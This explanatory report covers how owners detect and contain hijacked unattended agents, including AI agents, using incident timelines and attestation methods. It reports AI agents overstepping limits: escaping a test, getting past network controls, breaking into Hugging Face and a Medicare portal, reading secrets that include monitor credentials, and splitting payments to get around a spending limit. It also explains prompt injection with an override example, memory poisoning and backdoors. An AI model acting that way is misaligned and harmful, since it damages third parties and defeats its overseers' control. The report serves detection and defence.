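# Detecting that an unattended autonomous agent is no longer controlled by its owner

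## What it means for an owner to lose control

An unattended agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions while no person is watching it. Examples include a driverless taxi between fares and a survey drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The owner is the person or organisation entitled to direct the agent. Hijacking is when an outside party directs it against the owner's wishes. Because nobody is watching, the owner may learn of a hijacking late, or from a stranger. Methods for detecting a hijacking sooner and then stopping the agent come from vehicle security, aviation, industrial control and, most recently, AI research.

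Parties other than the owner often have the technical power to direct an agent. A carmaker can send new software to cars it sold years ago. A firm that uses an AI agent may rent the language model from one company and the computers from another. Having that power does not entitle these companies to use the agent for their own purposes.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tools such as mail, files, payments or a browser. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, notes in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that organisations can deploy agents "with little to no human oversight".

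Four ordinary cases show what hijacking would look like:

- A car stands in its owner's drive overnight, charging and waiting for updates. A thief's command unlocks it and starts the motor.
- A drone photographs crops along a planned route. Someone on the ground diverts it and it lands in the wrong field.
- A plant controller, a small industrial computer, keeps the water in a tank at a set level by opening and closing valves. An intruder changes the level.
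- An AI agent reads a company's incoming invoices each night and pays those that match an order. Text hidden in one invoice redirects a payment to a criminal's account.

### Four routes to loss of control

The most direct way to take control of an agent from its owner is to send it commands that look like the owner's. An agent normally accepts a command that arrives with the right credentials (a password, a cryptographic key or a login token) or over a connection it already treats as trusted. Anyone who steals the credentials or takes over the connection can then steer the agent with ordinary commands. UN Regulation No. 155, which requires carmakers to manage cyber risk, has an annex of threats they must consider, including break-ins to the servers behind the vehicles, session hijacking (taking over a connection in progress) and the manipulation of remote functions such as keys and immobilisers.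 An attacker does not need to break anything in the car, because it is designed to unlock when it receives a valid unlock command.

An attacker can also change the agent itself by altering its software. The same annex lists fabricated updates and theft of the software provider's cryptographic keys, which lets a false update pass as genuine. It also lists corruption of the software before the update process begins. The process then works correctly, and the car's copy matches the official copy even though both are corrupted. AI agents have more parts that an attacker might alter. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of leading risks from a software-security non-profit, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) warn of poisoned components that an agent loads while it is running. The model can be altered too. CAISI's notice mentions poisoned training data and planted backdoors,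 which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger.

An attacker can also falsify the agent's inputs without tampering with its software or command channel. For example, a drone's receiver works out the drone's position from the timing of satellite signals. If an attacker replaces those signals with false ones, the receiver computes a wrong position. The autopilot, though working correctly, then steers the drone off course to correct an error that does not exist.

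For an AI agent, the equivalent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to redirect it to the attacker's goal. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may do so. This can happen because a language model receives the owner's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database, by contrast, can keep instructions apart from data, so that it never runs a customer's surname as a command. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that a stranger can talk into misusing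 its powers, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness. The amount of damage an attacker can do depends on which tools the agent can use.

The evidence so far supports that pessimism. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model fell at least once. That is a low bar for the attackers, given so many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. But an agent that reads mail from strangers all night gives attackers many attempts too. (CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for prompt injection alone. Here the word covers all four routes.)

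The last route is through an employee of the owner, the manufacturer or the host, who doesn't need to break in because they already hold working credentials and perhaps the keys that sign updates. Abuse of privileges by staff is the first entry in the UN annex. Such a person counts as an "outside party", even if they work for the owner, because the owner never authorised what they are doing. They may send commands or change the software, in both cases with genuine credentials.

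These routes can be combined, and attackers often use a stolen key to alter the software. But the routes differ enough to limit what any single check can detect. For example, correctly verifying that an agent is running the right software gives its owner good evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The
 same check can't detect a thief using a valid password or a false satellite signal, because in both cases the software is unchanged and working as designed.

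### Hijacking, faults and uninstructed actions

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the company finds that its invoice agent has sent a supplier money it should not have received. If a bug misplaced a decimal point, that is a fault. If a planted instruction caused the payment, that is hijacking. But the agent may have split one large payment into several small ones to get around a spending limit and finish its task, without being told to get around the limit. That is an uninstructed action, which is a harmful or forbidden action that neither the owner nor an attacker directed.

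In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that distinguishes the second case from the third. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).) The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

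In their first footnote, the agencies count actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection, or from a model with an intentional backdoor, as *instructed*, because an attacker instructed them even though the owner did not. Under their definition, a prompt injection is therefore not the primary cause of a control incident. In a second footnote, they distinguish control incidents, which start with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which threaten a computer system or its information. One can lead to the other, as when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers without direction from anyone.

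Others had already divided the subject similarly. CAISI's notice of January 2026 separates attacks on models and planted backdoors from "uncompromised models" that still behave dangerously, for example by meeting a goal literally but in a way its designers did not intend. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list "goal hijack" and "rogue agents" separately.

This distinction depends on the cause of the agent's behavior, but the owner at first sees only the effects. A payment to an unknown account looks the same on a bank statement whatever caused it. A drone may drift off its route because of a false signal or a failing compass. An agent's victims may not know the cause either. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI agent, the company, which hosts AI models, did not yet know whose agent it was. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack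 against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), OpenAI admitted five days later that the agent was its own and had escaped from a test.

Power engineers have studied for some time how to tell a fault from an attack. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, look at networks of small energy sources such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. They point out that anomaly detectors on these networks can show that something is abnormal, but not whether a fault or an attack caused it. Some faults also go undetected. In weak sunlight, for example, the current from a short circuit between solar panels may be too small to trip the protective device. To find the cause of an anomaly, teams of analysts compare physical measurements with software logs, largely by hand, which takes a lot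 of time. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of this work and test their method on five case studies, including one that explores when it names the wrong cause.

If finding the cause is slow, the owner has to respond before it is known, because an agent that is sending money to the wrong place will keep sending it during the investigation. Whether the agent was hijacked or acted without instruction, the owner first halts the harmful activity, cuts off the agent's access and keeps the records. The cause then determines the fix. New passwords shut out a thief but don't stop a model that got round a spending limit unprompted, and replacing a sensor fixes neither problem. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond and recover ineffectively, leaving the system more vulnerable than before.

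### What the missing person did

For most of the history of machines, someone was there. That person did three jobs, usually without thinking of them as security.

If an attacker makes a car's navigation system show the wrong town, the driver can notice by looking out of the window. An unattended agent has an independent source of information like this only if somebody built it in. An AI agent may also show few signs of an attack at first. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on the subject, warns that an injected instruction can change an agent's goals and then its plans, with effects that stay hidden until the agent has taken many intermediate steps.

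An owner can also control an agent by approving its actions, which gives the owner a chance to check them first. A clerk who must sign off each large payment, for example, may telephone the supplier before doing so. CAISI's notice lists human approval of consequential actions among the possible controls on AI agents, and an owner who leaves the agent to run overnight has given up that control, at least for the night. Approval is an imperfect control even when someone is there to give it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe operators who approved harmful actions because the agent's explanation was confident and polished.

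A person beside a machine can usually cut its power in seconds, even if the control software no longer works. Stopping a drone several kilometres away requires a radio link or an onboard device that acts by itself, and an attacker who has captured the command channel may also control the link.

Owners do not always leave agents unattended out of carelessness. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because of the volume of data, CyberScoop reported.

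### Detection time and containment time

How much harm a hijacked agent does depends heavily on how long it stays hijacked. That period has two parts. Detection time runs from the takeover to the first warning that reaches someone or something able to act. Containment time runs from that warning to the moment the agent can do no further harm. The harm window is the two together:

harm window = detection time + containment time

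Suppose an attacker takes over the invoice agent at 02:00. At 02:01 the payment software writes an error to a log that nobody reads at night. At 02:25 an engineer's phone rings, and at 02:35 the engineer finishes cutting off the agent's access to the bank. Detection time is 25 minutes rather than 1, because the log entry reached no one who could act on it. Containment time is 10 minutes, so the harm window is 35 minutes. If the agent makes one fraudulent payment a minute, the company loses about 35 payments.

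Alerting the engineer sooner would help more than speeding up the cut-off. If the engineer were still phoned at 02:25 but the cut-off were instant, the company would save 10 payments and lose 25. Sending the 02:01 error straight to the engineer, who would still need 10 minutes, would shorten the window to 11 minutes. Having the error trigger the cut-off automatically would shorten it further, but this works well only if the error nearly always means a hijacking. If it usually means a mistyped invoice, the company will keep stopping its own payments needlessly.

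The start and end of a loss of control are both easy to misdate. The loss ends when the agent stops or its owner regains control, which can be some time after someone sends the stop command. A drone travelling at 15 metres a second covers another 900 metres in each minute of that delay. The start can be harder to date, because a takeover may come well before any visible sign of it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe attacks that poison an AI agent's stored memory and change its behaviour long after the original contact. An owner who counts from the first strange payment would then record a detection time far shorter than the real one.

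## How past takeovers were noticed and how long it took

Investigators have dated enough real incidents to give figures for detection time and containment time, though rarely for both in the same case. The oldest incidents, which are also the best studied, were takeovers of machines.

### Plants, a drone and a car

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, by altering the programs of the controllers that ran them. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who took the code apart, showed in his 2013 analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge* that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack ran. The operators therefore saw normal readings on their screens during the attack. Centrifuges of that type often broke anyway, so the breakages had an ordinary explanation.

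Stuxnet was discovered far from the centrifuges it targeted at Natanz. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus firm in Belarus, found it while investigating why a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting. The security company Symantec traced the first infections with that version to June 2009, so detection took about 12 months. Symantec's researchers later identified an older version that somebody had submitted to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, 31 months before the discovery. Siemens, which made the controllers, released a removal tool within weeks of the discovery, but there is no public date for when Natanz was clean.

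In the Triton intrusion of 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are separate computers that shut a process down when, for example, its pressure goes out of bounds. FireEye, a security firm that investigated, reported that some of the controllers tripped and stopped the plant in August because their redundant processors compared program code and the copies did not match. The intruders probably did not intend the shutdown. The plant's owner investigated its cause, which led to the discovery of the malicious software.

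Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said that a controller had also shut down in June, and that the people who examined it blamed a mechanical failure and restarted the plant. About two months passed before anyone understood that first warning. FireEye later estimated that the intruders spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they reached the workstation from which engineers program the safety system.

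Two other well-known cases were demonstrations. In one, in June 2012, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false satellite signals at a small helicopter drone hovering over White Sands, New Mexico, from more than half a kilometre away. The drone's navigation system calculated that it was rising, so the autopilot made it dive. A safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground. The takeover ended almost at once, but only because the pilot could see the drone and knew the attack was coming.

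In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis, over the car's own cellular connection. The driver was a *Wired* reporter who had agreed to the experiment, so the case doesn't show how long detection would take, but it does allow a comparison of two ways to contain the same problem. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, for nearly nine months. On 16 July the company offered a software patch, which owners had to install from a USB stick or have a dealer install. *Wired* published its story on 21 July. Two days later the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked the kind of traffic the researchers had used, which took effect across the fleet at once and required no action from owners. The day after that, Fiat Chrysler announced a safety recall of about 1.4 million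 vehicles, which depended on each owner to act.

### AI agents whose keys or tools were taken

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It holds access tokens, strings of characters that let it into other software without a password. Thieves stole these tokens from Drift's maker, Salesloft, and used them to copy data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google's threat-intelligence group dated the thefts from 8 August 2025 and put the number of organisations potentially affected at more than 700. Twelve days later, on 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

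The harm window was therefore about 12 days. The date of the first internal warning is not public, so it is impossible to say how much of that time passed before detection. Customers found out later. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, said that its data was stolen between 12 and 17 August and that it was first notified on 23 August. The start date is also debatable, because a later investigation found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's code repositories since March. Watching the chat agent itself would not have helped, because it kept chatting normally while somebody else used its keys.

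A few days later, on 26 August 2025, someone published altered versions of Nx, a popular toolkit for programmers, in the "s1ngularity" attack. The code looked for passwords and keys on the machines of people who installed it, partly by instructing any AI coding tool it found there to search for them. In a study of how to detect attacks by AI agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite this as a case of attackers hijacking their targets' agents to manage the theft of data.

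According to the Nx team's timeline, a user publicly reported the problem about two hours after the first malicious version appeared. The registry that distributes the packages removed them a little over two hours after that. This was quick, partly because the malicious code put what it stole into public repositories, where anyone could find it. But removing the packages did not disable the keys that had already leaked, and attackers used some of them over the next few days to make victims' private code public.

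Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 with a database that any visitor could read. It held about 1.5 million keys, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found the flaw and told Moltbook's maintainer on 31 January, who fixed it in stages over the next few hours. The exposure had lasted a few days. This case is weaker than the others because nobody has shown that an attacker used the keys in that time.

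### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The two most closely documented cases of 2026 were uninstructed actions, but their owner still had to find out about them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of how well two of the company's models could exploit software flaws. The agents got past the controls on their internet access through a server that supplied them with software packages. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

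Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak from one of Hugging Face's production machines to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), noze's summary of the company's own reconstruction. Detection and containment together took just under 58 hours. Hugging Face's first disclosure gives no time for the initial warning, so it is unclear how much of that time each took.

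Hugging Face was warned of the break-in by a purpose-built detector that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The company credits the correlation of several signals with exposing the attack. According to noze's summary of the later reconstruction, several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but their priority stayed too low and they were not correlated while it was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Much of the attack fell on a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A fast response matters because the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

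OpenAI took far longer to realize what was happening, although it had early warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board where agents left each other notes, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on that server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

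Detecting that episode thus took about a day, and containing it took about eight days. The agents' traffic overwhelmed the server late on 4 July, and responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought up a rebuilt server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

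This time the alert that led to action came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked it whether any OpenAI data was affected. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after it was created.

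OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The notification came about a day after OpenAI's alert, but it was of little use as a warning because Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week before.

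### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the owner found out late and then took weeks to tell the victim. At around 4 or 5 am eastern Australian time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date of 18 June, which is consistent with the same hours in US time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent retrieved files that were not public, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

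OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, so detection took up to 54 days. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message 35 and a half hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

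More than a third of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed after OpenAI knew about the break-in. Containment time hardly applies to the agent, because OpenAI found no sign that it had set up continuing access. But the flaw in the portal was apparently still there for anyone else to exploit when the agency's testers confirmed it, 88 days after the agent had used it.

| Case and route | First warning came from | Detection time | Containment time and means | Notice to those affected |
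|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet: altered controller software | Antivirus firm examining a computer that kept restarting | About 12 months, or 31 from the oldest known version | No public date; removal tools | No date |
| Texas drone test, 2012: false satellite signals | Safety pilot | Almost at once (staged) | Almost at once; manual control | Participants knew |
| Jeep, 2015: commands over the cellular link | Researchers who found the flaw | None (staged) | About 9 months from first report; carrier's block, then safety recall | Public story 2 days before the block |
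| Triton, 2017: altered safety-controller software | Safety controllers tripping | Unknown; intruders in the network for almost a year before reaching the safety workstation | About 2 months from first trip to correct diagnosis; automatic shutdown | Owner was the victim |
| Drift, 2025: stolen tokens | Not public | 12 days, together with containment | Mass revocation of tokens | 3 days after revocation (Cloudflare) |
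| s1ngularity, 2025: altered packages that instructed AI tools | A user's public post | About 2 hours | About 2 hours; registry removed the packages | Public post was the notice |
| Moltbook, 2026: exposed keys | Outside researchers | A few days of exposure | A few hours; database closed | Public within days |
| Hugging Face, as victim: uninstructed action | Its own anomaly detection | Under 58 hours, together with containment | Network access cut | Public disclosure 3 days later |
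| OpenAI, as owner of the same agents | Its own monitoring tool | About 1 day in June; 11.5 days in July | About 8 days; then 5.5 hours to begin stopping the runs | 1 day after the July alert |
| Medicare portal, 2026: uninstructed action | OpenAI's review of old runs | Up to 54 days | No stop recorded | At least 29 days after detection |

### Where the warnings came from

Seven incidents remain after excluding the drone and the Jeep, whose "victims" knew about the takeover in advance. In three of the seven (Stuxnet, the Nx packages and Moltbook), someone outside the owner's organisation gave the first warning. Side effects revealed two, again including Stuxnet. In Stuxnet, a computer kept restarting, and in the other, a safety controller stopped a plant because two copies of its code differed. OpenAI similarly noticed a problem in early July because of an overloaded server, after its staff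 had dismissed the first alert.

Purpose-built detection gave the first effective warning to Hugging Face, and to OpenAI on 19 July, and a purpose-built search of old records found the Medicare breach. All of these cases involved uninstructed action. No detector designed to catch hijackings gave the first warning of one in this group, unless the unpublished signal in the Drift case came from such a detector. Little can be concluded from this, because there are only seven incidents and attacks caught in the first minute do not usually become famous.

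Owners probably should not count on outsiders to notice future takeovers either. An outsider can raise the alarm only if some sign of the takeover is public, as the stolen Nx data was. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks run by AI agents to be spread over several models and vendors, so that no single observer sees enough of an attack to recognize it. They also expect these attacks to blend in with the legitimate agents already working on a network.

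Much of the delay came after the first signal. When a controller tripped at the Saudi plant in June, staff took it for a mechanical failure. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scanning to their own test and let the test run. Hugging Face's software was producing signals during the weekend, and OpenAI's email sat in an inbox at Services Australia for a day and a half. More sensitive detectors would not have helped much in any of these cases, because someone still had to read the warning and believe it. In two of them, an innocent explanation was readily available.

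Takeovers were contained fastest where one organisation controlled something that every affected agent depended on. Sprint could block traffic to all the Jeeps; Salesforce and Salesloft could cancel every token; and the package registry could withdraw Nx for everybody. These measures did not recover data that thieves had already copied.

### Why the true times are probably longer

The table omits takeovers that nobody noticed, which are the ones with the longest detection times. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through its records. An owner without such records could not have done this, and Services Australia might never have heard about the breach. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack,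 and that one of them had gone undetected for months.

Detection times also depend on which start date is used. Stuxnet's more than doubles if it is counted from the older version. The Drift thefts lasted 12 days, but the intrusion behind them began about five months before the tokens were revoked. OpenAI's detection time is three days shorter if it is counted from 11 July, when its agents got into Hugging Face's production machines, rather than from 8 July, when they reached the internet.

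The two demonstrations proved that a takeover was technically possible on that drone and that car. They provide no evidence of how long an owner would have taken to notice a real attack, because Humphreys had a pilot standing by and the *Wired* reporter knew who was interfering with the Jeep.

Most of these dates come from companies describing their own failures. METR (2026) independently reviewed how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack but did not examine OpenAI's investigation process, so its review does not verify the company's account of when it knew what. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, also said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. The hour-by-hour figures for OpenAI's response still come largely from its own report.

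## Checking the agent's software and the source of its commands

In the Triton intrusion, safety controllers shut the plant down because two copies of their program no longer matched. Owners can make that kind of comparison deliberately through remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report that lets them check what software it is running. Attestation suits unattended agents because nobody has to be near the machine, and because it can reveal altered software before the machine does anything visibly wrong.

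The report of what software a device is running has to come from a part of the device that an intruder cannot rewrite. An intruder who controls the software also controls what it reports, just as Stuxnet controlled what the operators at Natanz saw on their screens.

### The steps of an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the roles in the process. The document is better known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2023 as an informational text, which describes who does what without fixing a message format. The *attester* is the device whose software is in question. The *verifier*, usually a server, evaluates the device's report. The *relying party* is the person or system that acts on the verdict, for instance by letting the device onto a network. A typical exchange has five steps:

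1. The device measures its software. A measurement is usually a hash, a short string computed from a file, which comes out completely different if anyone changes even one character of the file. A small program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system before starting that, and so on.
2. The verifier sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
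3. A protected chip in the device signs the measurements and the nonce together, with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, a list of approved hashes that usually comes from the manufacturer.
5. The relying party receives the verdict and decides what the device may do.

The chip is often a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Software can't write whatever it likes into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only have the chip combine a new measurement with the value already there:

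new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on everything the device loaded and the order in which it was loaded. Malicious software can add to the register once it is running, but it can't undo the measurement of itself that the previous program took before starting it. Restarting the device clears the registers, and measurement begins again from the read-only program.

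### One exchange with a delivery drone

Suppose a delivery drone charges at a depot between flights. Before each flight the verifier checks the drone, and the dispatch system releases a route only if the check succeeds. The approved hash of the flight software is 52be (real hashes are much longer).

At 09:00 the verifier sends the number 8351. The drone's chip signs a report containing the software hash, 52be, and the number 8351. Both are correct, so the drone gets its route. At 09:40, when the drone is back on the pad, an intruder changes one file in its flight software and the drone restarts. At 10:00 the verifier sends the number 2296. The hash is now e907, and the chip also signs this hash. The signature is genuine, but e907 is not on the approved list, so the dispatch system keeps the drone on the ground and alerts an engineer.

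The intruder might try to hide the change by making the drone resend its 09:00 report. That report has a genuine signature and an approved hash, but it contains the wrong random number. Editing the number would invalidate the signature.

| Report | Signature | Random number | Hash | Dispatch system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, normal | Valid | 8351, as sent | 52be, approved | Releases the route |
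| 10:00, changed file | Valid | 2296, as sent | e907, not approved | Holds the drone |
| 10:00, old report resent | Valid | 8351, but the verifier sent 2296 | 52be, approved | Holds the drone |
| 10:00, old report with the number edited | Invalid | 2296, as sent | 52be, approved | Holds the drone |

The detection time here is 20 minutes, the time between the intruder's change and the next check. Containment takes almost no time because the drone never leaves the pad.

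Sokolov (2026) ran a very similar exchange for an AI agent in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The appraising program accepted a fresh report, flagged one in which the measurement standing in for the AI model had changed, and rejected an old report resent in reply to a new random number. It also rejected a forged record of what the agent had done, because the genuine report contained a hash of the real record. This small demonstration ran on one developer's computer with a software imitation of a TPM, so it shows that the protocol works as designed but not that any particular chip would protect the key.

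The check also depends on correct reference values. The altered Nx packages of August 2025 came through the official registry, so an owner who took reference hashes from there while those packages were available would have approved the malicious version.

An uncorrupted device does not necessarily belong to the owner. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every uncorrupted laptop from the same manufacturer. The company needs a key specific to each device to tell them apart.

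### When to measure, how often and what

Many devices measure their software only at start-up. An altered file therefore shows up only at the next restart, and a plant controller may run for years without restarting. Sending the device more requests does not help by itself, because the chip will sign the same start-up measurements with each new random number. RFC 9334 makes the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still current.

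Measuring again while the device is running narrows this gap, and the interval then largely determines the detection time. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between detection time and processor use with AEGIS, their system for checking AI agents on shared supercomputers. When attacks started about halfway between two reports, detection took about 50 milliseconds if the agent's machine reported every 100 milliseconds, half a second if it reported every second, and 5 seconds if it reported every 10 seconds. At those three intervals, the verifier used 0.44%, 0.04% and 0.004% of processor time.

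All of this overhead is negligible on a supercomputer, but a battery-powered sensor has fewer resources to spare. RFC 9334 allows such devices to reuse a recent report instead of computing a new one, which means relying on older information.

The relying party always acts on information about the past, however short the interval. The drone could pass its check at 10:00:00 and receive a malicious change at 10:00:05, before take-off. Security engineers call this the gap between check and use. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device can always change just after it reports, and aim only to keep the report recent enough for the relying party's purposes.

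The size of the gap depends partly on how the verdict reaches the relying party. In RFC 9334's passport model, the verifier gives the drone a signed verdict that it can present to several relying parties, such as charging stations run by different companies. The stations don't have to contact the verifier each time, but the verdict gets older while the drone carries it. In the background-check model, each station forwards the drone's report to the verifier and waits for an answer. The result is more current, but a station can't complete the check while it is offline.

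The owner also has to choose what to measure. Checking only the operating system will miss a malicious application, but a check that covers every settings file will fail whenever an engineer makes a legitimate change, unless someone updates the approved list first. For an AI agent, the list should probably include the model. Sokolov points out that this takes deliberate engineering work, which not all operators do.

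### Attacks that leave the files unchanged

A hash of a program's file can't show how the program runs. Some memory errors let an attacker make a genuine program execute its own instructions in an order its developers never intended. The file is unchanged, so its hash still matches.

Control-flow attestation measures the route that a program takes through its own code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, built a version for small embedded devices and tried it on the software of a syringe pump, which they ran on a Raspberry Pi. They divided the program into blocks, each ending where the program can branch. At each branch, a protected part of the processor updates a running hash:

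new value = hash(old value, identity of the block just completed)

A TPM chains its start-up measurements in the same way, but it measures files rather than steps of execution. The device then signs the final value together with the verifier's random number. The verifier has already computed the value for every legitimate path, so any other value means that the program did not follow one of them.

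The report can also expose a subtler attack, in which the program follows a legitimate path that it should not have taken. For example, if an attacker changes a stored "logged in" flag from false to true, the program runs its administrator functions normally. Because each path has its own value, the verifier can see that the administrator path ran when nobody had logged in.

Loops complicate this scheme. A program that repeats a step 50 times produces a different hash from one that repeats it 51 times, and nested loops multiply the number of possible hashes. Abera and colleagues therefore measure each loop separately, as if it were a small program. Even so, they confine the method to simple single-threaded software, such as the pump's program, which has about 13,000 instructions. Working out every path through a large general-purpose program remains unsolved. Each branch also adds a hashing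 step, so programs that branch often have more overhead.

C-FLAT doesn't cover attacks that change only the data a program handles. If an attacker replaced a drone's destination in memory, the navigation software could send the drone to the wrong place while running exactly its usual sequence of instructions.

ARI, which Jinwen Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, extends run-time attestation to vehicles and drones on missions. A correct steering command can be dangerous if it arrives late, so ARI produces evidence about the timing of the control software as well as its execution. Measuring everything in detail would slow the control loop too much, so ARI divides the software into compartments and uses a policy to set how closely to measure each one. Wang and colleagues tested a prototype on five platforms.

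### Checking who sent a command

A valid signature on a command shows that the sender holds a particular key, while an attestation shows what software a device is running. Attesting Drift's chat agent, for example, would not have exposed the thieves who were using its tokens elsewhere. Malware on an owner's laptop can also send commands signed with the owner's real key.

Many small drones use MAVLink, a format for commands and flight data. In its second version, the ground station and the drone can share a secret key. The sender computes a short signature from the key, the message and a timestamp, and the drone rejects any message with a wrong signature or an out-of-date timestamp. Someone listening to the radio link therefore can't forge a command or replay an earlier one. But signing is optional, and anyone who obtains the key can sign commands as the owner.

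Cars have a similar problem on their internal networks. Bosch designed the CAN bus, which connects the controllers in most cars, in the 1980s without any way to authenticate the sender of a message. AUTOSAR, an industry consortium, has since specified an addition called Secure Onboard Communication. The sender attaches a short code computed with a secret key, along with a freshness value that lets the receiver detect replayed messages. This prevents a rogue device on the network from impersonating the brake controller, for example, but it does not help if the attacker has taken over a controller that holds the relevant key.

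Owners can combine the two kinds of evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe one use in power grids, traffic control and hazardous chemical processes, where equipment accepts a command only if the device that sent it has recently passed an attestation. A thief with a stolen password would then also need an approved device, but the equipment would still accept commands from an employee with an approved device and a genuine password.

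### Identifiers for AI agents

Many companies cannot yet tell which of their AI agents took a given action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, the access log can't show which of them sent a request, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

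Part of the difficulty is deciding what an identifier should refer to. It could be the model, which thousands of agents may share, or an agent's particular configuration of instructions and tools. It could also be one running copy of that configuration, or the authority that a person has delegated to it. Existing proposals cover different parts of this list:

- SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking some of its properties. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature option for authentication, but it does not settle what the program may do.
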